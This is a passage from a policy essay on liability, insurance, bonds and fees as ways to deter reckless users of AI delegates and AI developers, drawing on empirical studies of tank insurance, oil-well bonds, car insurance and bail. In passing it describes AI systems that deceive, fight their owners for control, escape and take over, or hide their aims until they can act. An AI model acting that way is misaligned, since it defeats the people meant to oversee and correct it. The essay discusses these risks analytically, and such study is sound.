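The study's main weakness is that only one state, Michigan, switched, and it was not typical. Among stations open throughout, Michigan's had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois, so meeting the 1998 corrosion deadline required more work there. That could explain some of the difference. Yin and colleagues rule out another explanation, that Michigan closed its fund because it expected fewer leaks, since the state's actuaries were forecasting more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998.

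Privately insured owners might also have kept leaks secret to hold their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because the penalty is $11,000 a day and regulators require an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removes a tank. They asked other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their funds.

The study provides little evidence about compulsion, because cover was compulsory in all three states throughout. The change was in Michigan, where owners began to pay a price that depended on their tanks. This supports the earlier worry that a flat, subsidised premium gives the owner of a rusting tank no reason to replace it.

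Michigan's insurers added to the work of public inspectors, although R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* presents mandatory insurance as an alternative to state inspection. A federal survey that Yin and colleagues cite found that Michigan inspected 30 to 40 percent of its stations a year, about as many as Illinois. The insurers also worked under federal standards that already specified what a safe tank was.

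### Driving out those who can't pay

Oil companies have to plug wells that stop producing, because unplugged wells can contaminate groundwater. A small company can go bankrupt and leave its well unplugged, and the state then has to deal with the "orphan" well. Texas had required some operators to post bonds since 1991, and a 2001 law extended the requirement to all of them. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the effects of that extension.

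Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't delay compliance. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of operators who already had to post a bond with that of similar operators who didn't yet. He also looked for a jump in departures from the industry when the rule began. The table, from his online appendix, shows the share of operators that left in each March-to-February year.

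| Operators by annual revenue | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth (up to about $27,000) | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth (up to $86,000) | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth (up to $251,000) | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth (up to $1.05 million) | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Many of the smallest operators left, while the largest were hardly affected. Departures fell below their old level in 2003, so the bond may have caused some firms to leave slightly earlier than they would have anyway. Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison to check that a wider shock in the oil business was not responsible. Relative to Louisiana, the rule raised the exit rate by 7.5 percentage points.

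Many of the wells stayed in use under new owners. In the year of the change, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of operators changed hands, compared with 9 percent in the years just before and after. Among their most productive leases, the share was 12.8 percent, compared with 3.9 percent. Output from the smallest four-fifths of operators fell by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Boomhower judges that much of the permanently lost production was oil and gas that was expensive to produce and may have cost society more than it was worth.

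Environmental damage also fell. Departing operators left about 3 orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest 80 percent of operators. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent relative to Louisiana.

Boomhower estimates, with many caveats, that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage. Nearly all of that comes from a roughly 3 percent chance that the well will contaminate a water source, which would cost over $4 million. On that estimate, thirteen fewer orphan wells a month would avoid nearly $19 million of damage a year.

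The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on departures, because most of it compares Texas before the law with Texas after it. Half the blowout records don't reliably identify the operator, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals. Violations began to fall around June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to comply. Operators may have been cleaning up their sites early to get a better price for their bond, but something else could have changed at the same time. Boomhower reviewed the state's other new oil and gas rules from those two years and found mostly procedural changes.

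It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from greater care. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, attributes part of the fall in violations to the worst small drillers leaving and larger, law-abiding firms taking over production. The best sign of greater care is that bonded firms that left later abandoned about 0.025 wells per lease they had operated, compared with 0.08 for firms that left before the rule. A firm that would lose its bond has a reason to plug its wells before it leaves. But the most careless firms may already have gone by then, which would also lower the average.

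The bond did not end well abandonment in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones, and that at least eight of the orphan wells had burst with brine since October 2024. A new law gives the state's regulator stricter rules to enforce from September 2027.

One reason may be that a company can sell its wells before it has to pay to plug them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8 percent of wells change operator in a typical year, and low-value wells go disproportionately to low-value firms. Five years after a sale, the idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged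 than idle wells that hadn't.

Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer. Others look like a way to leave the clean-up with a firm that will never pay for it. The comparison can't fully separate the two kinds of sale, and sellers may pick out the wells that would have been neglected anyway. Still, it suggests that when a bond is too small for the risk, the dangerous activity could move to whoever has the least to lose.

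Some states now match the bond more closely to the risk. *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, reports that Utah requires more financial backing from operators with more low-producing or at-risk wells. Utah has also limited "blanket" bonds, which cover many wells at once, for operators with a high risk of orphaning their wells.

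### Ordinary people under a duty to insure

Oil operators and filling stations are businesses, though the smallest Texan operators earned less than many employees do. Drivers are the largest group of private individuals required to carry liability cover. Massachusetts introduced the requirement in 1927, and the number of states with one reached 22 by 1975 and 45 by 1997.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used this gradual spread to study road deaths in every state from 1970 to 1998. Many states had introduced compulsory insurance together with no-fault rules, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and lawsuits are limited. To measure the effect of compulsory insurance alone, Cohen and Dehejia left out those states and years.

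Compulsory car insurance laws got more drivers insured, but their effect on deaths was unclear. Deaths fell slightly over the whole period and rose slightly within four years of a law, but neither change was statistically significant. An earlier study by Derrig and colleagues, which Cohen and Dehejia cite, also found no significant effect.

Cohen and Dehejia then tried to isolate the drivers who bought insurance only because the law required it. They used the laws as an instrument, assuming that a law could affect deaths only by changing how many drivers were insured. By this method, each fall of one percentage point in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2 percent. They interpreted this as moral hazard, with newly insured people driving less carefully.

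The two findings are hard to reconcile. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, so the second estimate implies nearly 5 percent more deaths, and the direct comparison should have shown a rise of about that size. It probably didn't because the figures for uninsured drivers start in 1976, six years after the figures for deaths. A result that changes with the years included is fragile, so the more cautious conclusion is that compulsory car insurance didn't clearly make the roads safer and may have made them somewhat more dangerous.

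Cohen and Dehejia's finding on no-fault rules is more useful for thinking about reckless principals. When states limited drivers' liability to one another, traffic deaths rose by about 6 percent. Some earlier studies had also found more deaths, but one found fewer and others found no change. If Cohen and Dehejia are right, drivers respond to the threat of liability even though a crash could kill them too. The pond seller drinks from a different river, so his own safety gives him little reason to be careful, and nearly all of his caution would have to come from liability and premiums.

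Car insurance was made compulsory mainly to compensate victims, and it does that even though it has failed to prevent deaths. As a safety measure, it has a weakness that personal cover for delegates would probably share. For most of the study period, insurers knew an ordinary driver's age, car and past claims but had no way to monitor his driving. The trackers described above, which made willing drivers safer, came later.

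Commercial bail is the closest existing case of a private surety answering for one person's conduct. In most American states, a defendant who can't afford bail can pay a bondsman a fee, often a tenth of the bail, to guarantee the full amount to the court. If the defendant doesn't appear, the bondsman must pay unless he brings the defendant back in time. He may therefore ask relatives to sign as well, telephone the defendant before the hearing, and hire a bounty hunter if the defendant disappears.

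*The Fugitive* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2004) compared felony defendants freed on bail bonds with defendants released on a promise to return, matching the two groups on recorded characteristics such as the charge and criminal record. The bonded defendants were 28 percent less likely to miss their court date, and those who missed it were 53 percent less likely to stay at large for a long time. Defendants who had put up the full bail in cash also tended to appear, but those who fled were harder to recover because nobody with money at stake was looking for them.

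Matching can't correct for differences that aren't in the records. If a bondsman turns away clients who seem likely to run, the clients he keeps are more reliable, so his success comes partly from selection, not just supervision. This selection also harms the people he refuses, since they may wait in jail without having been convicted.

Aurélie Ouss and Megan Stevenson's *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (2023) examines a policy change in Philadelphia, where the prosecutor stopped asking for money bail on many lesser charges in 2018. More defendants went free without putting up money, and they missed court no more often than before. This casts doubt on whether money deters defendants in minor cases, but the study doesn't test the effect of bondsmen, who also track down defendants who miss court.

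### When insurers work on safety themselves

Some of the most impressive examples of insurers preventing harm are historical and have no comparison group. In 1835 a Rhode Island mill owner, Zachariah Allen, asked for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer against fire. His insurer refused, so he and other mill owners founded a mutual company that inspected its members' mills and set their premiums according to what it found. Later in the century, electric wiring created a new fire risk. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, founded Underwriters Laboratories, the testing body that Weil takes as his model.

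These institutions spread good practice when governments did little to promote it. It is impossible to say how much they reduced fires, because the owners who joined a safety-minded mutual were probably careful already. Mills were also much easier to inspect than a modern individual's affairs, because an inspector who visited once a year would find most of the same machinery in the same place.

Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and since the 1990s it has crashed new models into barriers and published ratings that buyers can compare. Car insurers have also lobbied for stricter regulation, which Trout counts among the ways insurers cut their losses. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not properly justified dropping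 it.

The insurers made cars safer for careful and reckless drivers alike, but this did not make any individual policyholder drive better. The industry shared the cost, so no single insurer had to recover it from its own customers. The equivalent for delegates would be a jointly funded laboratory that ran the reckless-orders test on each new version and published the results. That would put pressure on developers, whose products every principal uses. It could do a lot of good even if the pond seller never paid a premium.

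Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. Companies buy it, mostly by choice, to cover the cost of data breaches and ransomware. Its supporters expected insurers to learn which defences work and to reward clients who adopted them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, 2025) presents the failure of that expectation as a warning for AI policy.

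For years many cyber insurers relied on short questionnaires and had poor data on which precautions prevented losses. They began to require basic defences, such as a second proof of identity at login, mainly after ransomware claims surged around 2020. They also hired lawyers to hide damaging findings, which kept those findings from others who might have learned from them.

This differs from the fuel tanks partly because a steel tank corrodes at a rate engineers know, while hackers change their methods when an insurer publishes its prices, and the software they attack changes every month. A client's security also depends on habits that a form can't capture. Delegates are more like software than tanks in all these ways, although a fixed hazard such as releasing a microbe could be treated more like a tank.

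The comparison with cyber insurance is also limited, because that cover is usually voluntary and much of it pays for the client's own losses. Clients therefore already had a reason to be careful, which left insurers with less carelessness to correct than they would find in someone who endangers only strangers.

### What carries over to people with delegates

Requiring every principal to carry cover would look most like compulsory car insurance, with millions of private customers, a standard policy and a fairly low minimum. The evidence of improved safety is weakest for car insurance. The fuel-tank results are better, but they depended on insurers being able to tell safe tanks from dangerous ones cheaply.

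Some uses of a delegate could meet that condition. Before covering the release of a new organism, an insurer could ask for a field test from an approved laboratory, much as Zurich asked whether tanks had double walls. The premium would then have the same effect as in Michigan, where some owners replaced bad equipment and others gave up. This supports compulsory cover for a short list of dangerous activities whose precautions are already known. Michigan also had federal standards and state inspectors to establish what counted as a safe tank, and someone would have to do the same for microbes.

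The Texas results suggest that people with modest savings would be among those who give up, since they resemble the smallest oil operators, more than a quarter of whom left in a single year. Some of those operators were dangerous and others were merely poor, and a bond requirement affects both alike unless the surety distinguishes between them. When the small operators left, larger firms took over their best wells. A good project that its inventor can't insure might also find a buyer, but a delegate's help with a private hobby or a tiny business would probably stop.

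Bail is an encouraging precedent because it involves people with a strong motive to break their promise. But a bondsman's job is unusually simple. His client only has to appear in a particular courtroom on a particular day, and everyone knows at once whether he did. If he runs, the bondsman can often fix the problem by bringing him back. The pond seller's insurer would have to watch for reckless instructions to the AI all year, and it couldn't retrieve the microbe once it was in the river.

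Tank owners' cover was also larger relative to the damage. They had to carry $1 million of cover for leaks that cost $125,000 on average, so insurance could pay for most leaks in full, whereas the pond seller's $5 million would pay for only a tenth of the damage. A tank is also easier to trace than a microbe, because it stays where it was buried and inspectors can find it years later. Nearly all the leaks and orphan wells were by-products of saving money. The pond seller's damage would be too, but a deliberate poisoning of the town would not.

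Rare disasters would also make it very hard to tell whether a rule was working. Yin and colleagues could detect Michigan's improvement because its stations had well over a thousand leaks a year before the switch. Suppose 26,000 principals, about the number of stations Michigan had, each ran a one in ten thousand chance of a catastrophe every year. Over eight years there would be about 21 catastrophes without compulsory cover. If cover prevented a fifth of them, there would be about 17, and a difference of four could easily be due to chance. Regulators would have to judge the scheme by near misses and by how many people ran their tests.

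## What if the harm is larger than anyone can pay?

The pond seller's $300,000 would never cover the damage from a spoiled water supply, so compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money. But that money is limited too, so in a large enough disaster the insurer would also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes.

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and he thinks a catastrophe involving AI could cost as much or more. If a hobbyist used AI to help him breed microbes at home, with a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting an epidemic on that scale, the fair premium for full coverage would be $16 million a year. No insurer has $16 trillion. If the policy paid at most $1 billion, the fair premium would be $1,000 a year, or 1/16,000 of the expected harm.

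That leaves him little reason to be careful. If spending $5,000 a year on sealed equipment would cut the chance to one in ten million, the public would gain $14.4 million a year on average. But his premium would fall by only $900, so he wouldn't buy the equipment. Under the rule worked out earlier, he would buy it only if he had to carry about $5.6 billion of cover.

In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. An individual could not buy anything close to that. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that they probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover, even to the leading AI developers. For a few hundred million, he expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, so $300 million of cover would cost at least $18 million a year. Most of that charge is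 there because insurers don't know the odds. An insurer that can't tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk will charge the hobbyist and someone with sealed equipment the same, and both would give up at that price.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reviews the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable, such as whether losses are accidental and whether the largest possible loss is limited. A $1 billion policy limit technically meets the second test, because the insurer can never owe more than that. But if an epidemic causes more than $1 billion in damage, the victims bear the rest.

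### Claims that nobody could pay or collect

Insurers can run out of money on much smaller losses if the claims arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells $5 million of cover to each of 10,000 principals, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing that much harm in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $50 million. It would face more than 20 claims in only about one year in 600, so $100 million of capital would nearly always be enough.

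Suppose that all 10,000 delegates run on the same model, and the model has overlooked one way that a microbe can survive water treatment. In 999 years out of 1,000 there are no claims, but in the other year every client has a claim and the insurer owes $50 billion. The average is still $50 million a year and the fair premium is still $5,000 each, but an insurer with $100 million could pay only $10,000 on each $5 million claim. Real delegates would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they get different instructions from their principals but rely on the same few models to identify what is dangerous.

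Insurers can withdraw cover after a large loss even when they survive it. Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout reports that the attacks that month caused about $80 billion in damage, of which insurers bore $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. If the law required cover for any use of a delegate, a similar shock could take delegates away from people who had used them only to write letters.

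In some disasters, the amount of cover makes no difference. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that nobody could sue over human extinction or after a catastrophe that left the courts unable to function. To deter people from causing such harms, a law has to make somebody pay beforehand.

### Penalties for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes penalizing AI developers for smaller accidents of the same kind. After a near miss involving an AI system, a court would award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. Weil describes this as pulling the expected liability forward.

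In the interview he imagines a system that did modest harm but had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, and the expected cost of the risk is $1 billion. He then adds a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, which adds $80 billion at the same value per life. Courts would divide such sums among all the smaller cases they expected the risk to produce.

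This could work very well on the pond seller. Suppose that for every town whose water goes bad, there are 20 ponds where the microbe escapes, kills $20,000 worth of a neighbour's fish and spreads no further. The seller has $5 million of cover, which leaves $45 million of the possible damage to the town uninsured. Dividing that by 20 gives a penalty of $2.25 million for each fish kill. The untested microbe has a 20 percent chance of killing fish, so the penalties would cost his insurer $450,000 on average. Cover for the town costs another $50,000. Excluding compensation for the fish, his fair premium is now $500,000, which equals the average damage to the town, although his insurer never pays more than $5 million for one accident. He can't afford that premium, so he has to run the test.

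The insurer has to be allowed to pay the penalty. If the seller had to pay it himself, a $2.25 million penalty would deter him no more than a $300,000 one.

Punitive damages can deal with uninsurable harms only if there are enough near misses. Weil says that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, the limit is ten times that amount. If an epidemic would cost $16 trillion and the largest policy is $10 billion, there would therefore have to be 1,600 near misses for each epidemic. If the hobbyist has $5 million of cover, the number is 3.2 million. Since his chance of causing an epidemic is one in a million each year, he would need to have about three near misses a year and pay $5 million for each.

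Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule for developers. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, he is concerned with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He thinks there would probably be many near misses for every such disaster. He would make owners strictly liable, require them to insure, and set the damages by a formula:

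*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. *N* counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
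- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property from people other than its owner.

Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $80,000 and *F* at 5. The dead fish make *H* $20,000, so the sum in brackets is $100,000. The pond seller's delegate is an agent and has a wide range of tasks, so *N* is two and the damages are $2.5 million. If it had also lied and stolen, *N* would be four and the damages would be $62.5 million.

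Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. He objects that Hanson's formula is arbitrary and gives every condition the same weight, and that a system can be partly self-improving. The formula also fits reckless principals poorly, because most of its conditions describe misbehaviour by the machine. A seller who ran the field test and one who skipped it would owe the same $2.5 million for the same dead fish, unless a court called the second seller's conduct negligent monitoring. A list for principals should include whether the delegate gave a warning, whether the principal overrode the warning, and whether the harm could have spread.

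American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil doubts that they will drop that requirement. A reckless principal is more likely to meet it than a developer is, and the pond seller probably does, because he read the warning and ignored it. But the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's loss, and $2.25 million is more than 100 times the value of the fish. Weil thinks a statute might ease this problem by giving people notice. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts to estimate these risks inconsistently, and suspects that defendants would find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures.

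Large penalties also give people a strong reason to hide near misses. If the neighbour would receive only $20,000 of a $2.25 million penalty, with the rest going to the state, a private payment of $30,000 for his silence would leave both him and the seller's insurer better off. Paying him the whole penalty would make his silence harder to buy, but it might also tempt him to let his fish die to collect it.

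The seller could also get rid of the near misses without making the town safer. Suppose he finds a strain that kills fish half as often but is just as likely to reach the town. Weil's method would double the penalty for each fish kill to $4.5 million, so the seller would gain nothing. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the method is designed to lower expected punitive damages when the uninsurable risk is cut, but not when the small harms are reduced without being eliminated. However, a strain that kills fish a quarter as often would need a $9 million penalty, which is more than his cover. A strain that never kills fish would bring no penalties, and the town would be in as much danger as before.

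Weil concedes the point about developers in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would have courts give heavy weight to whether preventing the small harm would also have prevented the large one. That helps only if there is a small harm to take to court, and some catastrophes may happen without one. The first outbreak of the hobbyist's microbe could be the epidemic, and an AI system that hides its aims until it can act on them might never cause a smaller case. Weil accepts that this is a gap, but answers that near misses need not be common, as long as developers expect one before the catastrophe, and that a slightly different version of the same system would probably have produced one. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, he says, it may be necessary to consider having a regulator approve AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

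### Sharing the bill

American law handles large losses from nuclear accidents by spreading them among more payers. Trout and colleagues describe three layers under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million of damage, the whole nuclear industry pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government deals with the rest. The industry's layer is retrospective, meaning that after an accident at one reactor, the operators of all the others owe a share.

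Weil would copy this arrangement for AI developers, so that each would owe part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that this would lead firms to monitor one another.

A hundred million individual principals could raise $13 billion by paying $130 each, but they would have almost no reason to monitor one another. If the pond seller did $50 million of damage, each member of the pool would owe 50 cents, which is too little to make anyone ask about a stranger's field test. In a pool of 50 pond sellers, each would owe $1 million, so they would monitor one another closely, but few of them could pay. After a $16 trillion epidemic, each of the hundred million would owe $160,000, and many of them would be ill or out of work.

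Nuclear operators are few enough to watch one another and rich enough to pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires every member to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of passing them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes the industry's successful self-policing to peer pressure, a shared public reputation, and the constant threat of government action. A hundred million principals would have very little peer pressure or shared reputation.

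Trout wants a single specialised insurer for the most advanced AI developers. Policymakers would encourage the developers to form a mutual. If the developers didn't, the government would force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool through which they sell cover that none of them will sell alone. Either body would probably have the market to itself, so no rival could profit from its safety research.

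The nuclear industry offers some good evidence that specialists can price rare disasters. A 1981 study that Trout cites calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate closer. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of this kind, priced the risk well, but its maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

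If all principals had to use one insurer, anyone it turned down would have nowhere else to go.

Trout and Weil disagree about whether to cap developers' liability. Trout favors a cap because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive, and because he thinks liability much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Weil objects that a cap like the one for nuclear operators makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. The dispute hardly affects individuals, because what they own already limits their liability.

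### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer may fail before it pays, but with a catastrophe bond, investors set the money aside in advance. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes them for AI developers. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he has a financial interest in the market.

The developer sets up a separate company that sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. Each year, the developer pays the investors a return called a coupon. If no defined catastrophe happens by the end of the bond's term, the investors get their money back. If one does, the company uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

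Unlike a contractor who posts a cash bond, a developer that issues a catastrophe bond loses none of the money in it, so the bond creates moral hazard, as insurance does. Reti and Weil would counter this by raising the coupon for developers who score badly on an independent safety index.

A bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay when a specified event is measured, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human help. That is faster, but somebody has to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Or it could pay when losses from AI across the whole industry pass a certain level. That avoids arguments over which developer was to blame, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

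A reader objected under the article that in the worst catastrophes "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry". This is plainly true of extinction, after which money in a safe account would be useless. But in an epidemic that left the courts and banks working, a bond could pay more reliably than an insurer.

The amounts these bonds could raise are small. Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year to covered catastrophes. Because the odds are so uncertain, they expect investors to demand a further four to six times that, for a total coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million in bonds. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Investors may also hesitate because a disaster bad enough to trigger the bonds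 would probably push down AI shares too.

At similar rates, a $50 million bond for one year would cost the pond seller between $250,000 and $350,000, more than the $200,000 he expects to earn. The bond would stop him from selling the untested microbe, but also the tested one, which is worth selling because it causes only $50,000 of harm on average. A large group of principals could issue a bond together and each pay much less, but then one member's recklessness would have very little effect on the coupon.

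### The government as last payer

After the 2001 attacks, the United States set up a terrorism insurance programme in which the government shares the largest losses. Weil offers it as a model for AI. The programme limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, though he notes that Congress could choose a higher figure.

The table compares the sources of money discussed so far with a $16 trillion loss. The last column shows the fair annual premium for the amount each source covers, if the chance of the loss is one in a million a year. The fair premium for the whole loss would be $16 million a year.

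| Who pays | Most they would pay | Share of the loss | Fair yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pond seller's insurer | $5 million | 1/3,200,000 | $5 |
| Investors in the first AI catastrophe bonds | $500 million | 1/32,000 | $500 |
| An insurer with a $1 billion limit | $1 billion | 1/16,000 | $1,000 |
| Insurers selling the largest policies | $10 billion | 1/1,600 | $10,000 |
| Nuclear insurers and operators together | $13.5 billion | about 1/1,200 | $13,500 |
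| Insurers and government under the terrorism programme | $100 billion | 1/160 | $100,000 |

Trout and colleagues suggest that a government that promises to pay could require security measures, disclosure and contributions from those it protects. They note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. But it matters a great deal how the fees are set. Nuclear plants were charged a fixed multiple of their maximum power output, which, as Trout observes, gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully once they had built it.

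Trout would instead charge AI developers a fee before each training run, based on the risk. To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest do best by being honest too. Trout acknowledges that they could collude, and would fine those who did.

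Unlike an insurance policy or a bond, a fee works as a tax on the risk even if nobody could ever pay the claim. The government could charge the hobbyist $16 million a year without having $16 trillion. That matters for extinction because, as Trout notes, governments couldn't pay those damages either. The sealed equipment would cut the fee to $1.6 million, so he would have a very good reason to buy it. In practice he couldn't afford either fee and would have to stop.

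Weil has doubts about such taxes. He told AXRP that if officials could judge in advance how dangerous a system was, they could simply decide whether to allow it. Judging individuals' projects would be harder still, because no panel of experts could review every idea from a hundred million delegates. The panel might be able to set fees for certain activities, such as breeding microbes that can infect people. But then a public body would be deciding what is dangerous, a job that supporters of compulsory insurance hoped to leave to insurers.

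### Do ordinary precautions prevent the largest disasters?

Since insurance would cover so little of a $16 trillion loss, a lot depends on whether premiums for smaller losses also reduce the largest risks. Weil argues that they do, because the precautions that prevent insurable losses from AI, such as better security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring, are largely the same ones that would prevent a catastrophe. His one example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which weakened safeguards and a breach of containment did limited damage. He thinks the worst scenarios would involve the same failures. That is plausible, but one incident can't show how much a precaution against small losses lowers the chance of a huge one.

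Precautions against ordinary damage could also benefit the public greatly by making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the hobbyist's microbes regularly ruin his neighbours' gardens, costing his insurer $3,000 a year. A $2,000 air filter would prevent four-fifths of that damage and take $2,400 off his premium, so he buys it. If the filter also halves the chance of an epidemic, the public gains another $8 million a year on average. But he still won't pay $5,000 for the sealed equipment if it prevents only epidemics.

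The Texas oil bonds give Weil's claim some support. They were meant to get wells plugged, and blowouts also fell, though perhaps partly because the worst operators left.

The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews are less encouraging. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, or improved their behaviour only slightly. Cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seemed to reduce harm. If people with AI delegates responded in the same way, a policy for small accidents might not make them more careful, and so might not help prevent larger ones either. This is one reason Trout wants compulsory cover to name the catastrophes it includes.

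The pond seller's field test protects both the fish and the town because the same escape threatens both. If he chose a strain that spared the fish but lasted longer in drinking water, his ordinary claims would fall while the danger to the town grew. The sealed equipment has no effect on the hobbyist's ordinary claims, so the law would have to require it directly.

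## Why does the price not stop people who want the harm or expect to die?

A law requiring the hobbyist to buy sealed equipment would probably work, because he doesn't want an epidemic and has no reason to break the seals. Now suppose a farmer upstream wants to contaminate the town's water as revenge for losing half his land to its bypass. He plans to use his delegate to obtain a microbe that survives water treatment, and to release it above the intake.

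### Where the price stops working

Let *B* be what the project is worth to the farmer in money, *A* what he must pay before he can act, *L* what he would lose afterwards, and *r* the chance that he loses it. He goes ahead if

*B* > *A* + *r* × *L*.

The pond seller follows the same rule. His *B* is the $200,000 profit, which poisoning the town would not increase, while the farmer's *B* is the poisoning itself.

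A liability bond acts on *L*, the amount the farmer stands to lose. If he owns $100,000 and expects the police to catch him, he stands to lose $100,000. That stops him if revenge is worth $80,000 to him, but not if it is worth $2 million. A bigger bond from a surety company doesn't change this, because he would owe the company money he doesn't have. If he expects to die in the attack, the money would come out of his estate, so his *L* is zero whatever the size of the bond, unless he cares about his heirs.

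*A* has to pay the premium while he is alive, so it can stop him if it is more than the revenge is worth to him or more than he can raise. The second limit is more dependable, because even a man who values revenge above everything else has limited money. He may be able to raise more than it seems, though, because someone who expects to die can empty his pension and borrow on every credit card without planning to repay. A $5 million cash deposit would stop him in the same way, but it would also stop nearly everyone else.

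But the premium will reach that level only if the insurer knows what the farmer intends. The pond seller's project was dangerous because it lacked a field test, which an insurer can ask for. The farmer can apply for cover to sell an ordinary pond cleaner, submit a genuine test and pay $5,000, because nothing is wrong with the project he describes.

### How many such people there are

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) calls the most extreme of these people "the apocalyptic residual". They would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. Bostrom is writing about new technology that might let an ordinary person kill millions, not about insurance. He argues that people vary so much that for almost any action, however self-defeating, somebody will choose it. The possible motives he lists are hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion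 and curiosity, though later penalties can still deter extortionists, who want to live to spend the money. Bostrom says deterrence is inadequate against the apocalyptic residual "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. This is a guess, and direct evidence is scarce because nobody has yet had an easy way to destroy a city. He points out, though, that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

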